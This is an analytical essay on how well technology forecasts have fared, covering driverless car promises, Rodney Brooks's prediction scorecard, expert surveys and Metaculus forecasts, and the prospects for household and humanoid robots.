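Understanding AI describes three promises from companies developing driverless cars. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said that his 11-year-old son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". In 2016 Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. The same year Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years and that owning a car would "go the way of the DVD" by 2025.

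Urmson's deadline fell in late 2019. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in some Phoenix suburbs about a year later, so his forecast was nearly right there but badly wrong for teenagers almost everywhere else. Ford never built its car, and Argo AI, the self-driving company it backed, closed in 2022. Lyft gave about 828 million rides in 2024, or about 16 million a week. Even if all of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides went through Lyft, they would be only about 3% of Lyft's weekly total.

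*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a 2017 list of 20 such predictions by executives. By Brooks's count, none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true, even late.

The executives had seen self-driving cars that worked. In 1995 an experimental vehicle called Navlab V drove itself for more than 95% of a trip of roughly 4,200 kilometres from Washington, D.C., to San Diego, though a person may still have driven about 200 kilometres. It took another 25 years to get to a car with nobody in it. A demonstration shows that a machine can work under some conditions, but a company selling rides also has to handle conditions it did not choose.

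Companies' short-term targets can be more reliable. Waymo promised to add two cities in 2025 and did. But Tesla announced in October 2025 that it would have 500 driverless taxis in Austin by the end of the year, and a month later spoke of doubling its fleet, which would have meant about 60. Waymo's promise was easier to keep because it had already done the same thing in other cities.

### Four speeds of change

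Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people make bad predictions because they confuse processes that run at very different speeds.

A new research idea usually takes 10 to 20 years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take much longer. Researchers published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, but neural networks did not overtake other methods of labelling images until 2012. Once an idea works, major improvements may arrive every six months.

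Hype moves even faster. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025. About a year later, almost all the AI advertisements he saw on them were for agents.

The third process is the move from a well-engineered product to mass adoption. Brooks estimates that this takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware, which needs factories, suppliers and repair crews. In 1987 he first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway, and driverless taxis are still a tiny share of American cars.

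Technologies such as home electricity and shipping containers took more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape an economy. Some people see research results improve every few months and expect the whole economy to change almost as fast.

A 2017 news story claimed that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from 1 million to 50,000 in 10 to 20 years. Brooks (2017) pointed out that no robots were doing this work at the time. The 10-year mark is now less than a year away, and the United States still has more than a million of these workers.

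The same essay quotes Amara's law, named after the futurist Roy Amara, which says that people tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Brooks's example is the satellite positioning system GPS. The United States began launching its satellites in 1978 to help place bombs accurately, and nearly cancelled the programme several times. GPS now guides aircraft and helps synchronise power grids, and its receivers fit in a watch.

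Brooks's four time scales are a useful warning, but they are too imprecise to predict dates, and they have exceptions. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users within three years of its launch, although using a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a business around one. Brooks admits he did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, or about 38% a year. A complicated machine can therefore spread quickly if it works reliably and somebody keeps paying for it.

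### How well has Brooks done?

In January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. For most he gave the earliest year an event would happen, and for some the latest. The table lists the main predictions about robots and their status in autumn 2026.

| Prediction | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | 2032 or later | Waymo has offered something close since 2024 |
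| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 or later | Waymo serves 15 cities |
| A major city closes a large area to human drivers | 2027 to 2031 | No city is known to plan it |
| A robot carries parcels from a van to inside the front door | Demonstration 2025 or later, service 2028 or later | Neither, according to Brooks |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 or later | Not available |
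| A robot gets around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | Demonstration 2026 or later, affordable product 2035 or later | No demonstration by mid-2026, according to Brooks |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Suction grippers much better, jointed hands only slightly |

Brooks thinks his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. He concedes, for example, that he expected too much of conversational software, which he thought would handle long-term context by 2025.

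His grading is generous in at least two places. He acknowledges that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like the one he expected in 2032 at the earliest. But he labels this case "hemming and hawing" instead of marking himself wrong, because people help the cars remotely. His original wording did not exclude remote helpers, and the SAE standard allows remote assistance at Level 4. His better objection is that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door. Even so, a neutral grader would probably say he was several years too pessimistic.

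Brooks also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction. He got the timing of a major change right, but large language models are a form of deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers.

A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event happens before the stated date. Brooks now thinks he was too optimistic about cities banning human drivers, yet he still counts the 2027 part of that prediction as correct. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would score almost perfectly. The list is good evidence that Brooks can recognise exaggeration, but much weaker evidence that he can tell when something will happen.

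In mid-2026 Brooks closed several predictions early, including the forecast about 50 cities, which he relaxed to include services with remote operators. That forecast seems safe, since Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities in 2027 to prove him wrong. He also dismissed demonstrations of home robots as theatre, on sets with wide, clear walkways. Figure then tested its robots in 30 real homes, which partly answers his criticism, but nobody was living in the homes and the three chores did not require climbing stairs.

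### Laundry, races and sudden progress

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about when AI would reach various milestones. Only a few dozen people answered each question, so the median dates are rough.

The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop worker by about 2022, but that has not happened. DYNA's robots fold towels to a commercial standard, but a shop worker also folds shirts, trousers and dresses, and most household robots are still much slower than people. The researchers also expected a robot to be able to assemble any LEGO set from its instructions by about 2025, and no company appears to have shown one that can.

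They may have been too cautious about running. Their median date for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets was about 2028. At a Beijing competition in August 2026, Understanding AI reports, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record. A year earlier, the fastest robot there had needed more than 20 seconds. To beat the human road record for 5 kilometres, a robot would have to average about 6.5 metres a second, less than 60% of the sprinting robot's pace, but for nearly 13 minutes without overheating.

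The researchers made their largest error on mathematics. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard university contest, in about 2050, but AI systems were scoring at that level by 2025. As Moravec's paradox would suggest, the researchers were too pessimistic about mathematics and too optimistic about laundry.

Learning helps explain the sudden progress in running. Engineers used to control a walking robot with a simplified physical model that treated it as a weight balanced on a single light leg. Scott Kuindersma of Boston Dynamics told Quanta Magazine (2026) that this model has "gone by the wayside". A policy trained by trial and error now handles balance, coordination and avoiding collisions. Researchers had tried such learning before, but according to Sangbae Kim of MIT, robots with conventional motors broke when the policy made a mistake. His group's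 tougher, more responsive motors helped make the method practical. Someone extrapolating from the older robots would have missed the effect of combining learning with these motors.

Benjie Holson was also surprised by how quickly robot dexterity improved. He had expected the hardest tasks in his humanoid Olympics to remain unsolved for a year or more. He told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away. He did not shorten his estimate further because reliability takes so long to achieve. Google's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, he said, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

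Progress since then has been uneven. In January 2026 Holson published a harder list, which includes hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI found no announced solutions. But in August two companies, Generalist and Skild AI, said their latest models could learn a new task from one demonstration. If outside tests confirm this, it would remove much of the cost of preparing a robot for each job. Reliability would still need separate proof, because a robot can learn a task from one demonstration and still fail at it one time in ten.

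### What forecasters expect now

In April 2026, Denain and Rivière released a series of robotics questions with Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts that the site later scores. *Questions by exmateriae*, by a frequent user of the site, lists several questions that appear to belong to the series, with estimates from mid-October. An older Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, concerns a robot that costs less than $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. In July 2026, forecasters put the chance of such a robot before 2030 at 74%.

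In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks expects the dexterity of deployed robots to "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to stand near unless somebody invents new mechanical systems for them. He gives no date for driverless cars, but says that whether they make money will depend on how often humans have to intervene.

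Many of the earliest dates come from people with something to sell. The last column of the table shows each forecaster's interest.

| Date | Forecast | Forecaster | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | NEO humanoids reach US homes, with remote help for harder chores | 1X | Seller |
| By late 2028 | A robot assembles others like itself | Alex Gajewski, Pantograph | Seller |
| 2028 | Atlas organises parts in regular factory use | Hyundai | Owns Boston Dynamics |
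| November 2029 | A robot on sale builds IKEA furniture on its own | 32 Metaculus forecasters | No known stake |
| February 2030 | A robot on sale builds a personal computer on its own | 23 Metaculus forecasters | No known stake |
| 2030 | Humanoids in 10% of US households | Head of a humanoid company, cited by Brooks | Seller |
| August 2032 | General-purpose robots build a small house on their own | 16 Metaculus forecasters | No known stake |
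| 2032 or later | Useful home robots | Benjie Holson | Works at OpenAI |
| Beyond 2036 | Robot hands still far worse than human ones | Brooks | Sells wheeled warehouse robots |
| 2050 | More than a billion humanoids in use | Morgan Stanley | Investment bank |

The claim about 10% of households is the least plausible. The United States has more than 130 million households, so 10% of them would need at least 13 million robots. Denain and Rivière consider world production of 10 million a year possible, if ambitious, by the end of 2030. Even at that rate, it would take more than a year to make enough robots, and every one would have to go to an American home. Morgan Stanley's forecast of a billion robots is less extreme, since production growth of about 25% a year from 2030 could reach it if people kept buying.

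The Metaculus forecasters have less reason to exaggerate, but there are few of them. They expect two and a half years between a robot that can build a computer and one that can build a small house. That seems short, because a computer has perhaps a dozen parts that fit together in standard ways, while a house needs foundations, plumbing, wiring and a roof, often built in bad weather. The forecast makes more sense if "small house" means a cabin delivered as a kit.

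Probabilities are easier to score fairly than Brooks's "no earlier than" dates. One common method is the Brier score,

penalty = (p − outcome)²,

where p is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecasters who gave the $20,000 robot 74% will receive a penalty of about 0.07 if it appears in time and 0.55 if it does not. Unlike a "no earlier than" date, this method penalises both excessive optimism and excessive pessimism.

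The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, quoted by Understanding AI, give no date but write that robot manipulation now feels like self-driving cars did in 2015. They consider the recent progress a real breakthrough. Driverless taxis took five years from 2015 to serve the public in one area and 11 to reach 500,000 rides a week. If robots that handle objects followed the same course from 2026, they would have a limited public service in about 2031 and a large one, still restricted to certain places, in about 2037.

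Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more pessimistic because of what he calls the "100,000-year data gap". One person would need about that long to read all the text used to train a large language model, and robots have no comparable body of training data. The Robot Report contrasts his view with those of Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who expect humanoids to work as surgeons, factory workers or butlers within a few years. Both men run companies that would profit if this happened.

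Figure's collection of human video gives an idea of how fast the gap could close. At about 50,000 hours a day, it would take

100,000 × 8,766 / 50,000 ≈ 17,500 days,

or 48 years, to record 100,000 years of activity (a year has about 8,766 hours). If the amount recorded doubled every year, it would take less than six. The number of hours therefore may not be an obstacle for long, though this does not answer Brooks's objection that video leaves out touch.

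### What counts as a household robot?

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. The arrival date for household robots could reasonably be 2002, when the Roomba vacuum cleaner went on sale, or 2026, when 1X plans to deliver the first NEOs. Holson says 2032 at the earliest. Brooks says an affordable machine that can get around almost any home, even without doing chores, won't arrive until 2035 or later.

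Wording affects expert surveys too. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

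Companies usually demonstrate tasks much narrower than a whole occupation. In May 2026 Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off a shelf in a pharmaceutical warehouse and drop them into a chute. It needed about 40 seconds per box, though Galbot says newer versions are twice as fast. Staff had to train it on each new product, which the company said took five minutes. Galbot can truthfully say its robot works in a warehouse, but a customer can infer very little from that about when a robot could tidy a child's bedroom.

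The gap is just as wide for humanoids in the home. When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, It Can Think's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* described a substantial gap between what companies like 1X planned to show and what they had shown. A forecast that a humanoid will be on sale by a certain date can come true even if its owner has to book a remote operator for chores such as loading the dishwasher.

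At the other extreme, a promise that robots will do "anything a person can" is almost impossible to test before the robots exist. Brooks compares such a promise to magic. If nobody knows how an imagined machine works, nobody can say what its limits are, and its supporters can answer any objection by claiming it will be more powerful.

The meaning of a term can also change before a forecast comes due. Brooks has seen "flying car" come to mean an electric helicopter that cannot drive on a road, and he expects the meaning of "humanoid" to change in a similar way. In 2025 he predicted that there would be plenty of humanoid robots in 15 years, but that they would look like neither today's humanoids nor people. He thinks some will have three arms, or suction cups for hands.
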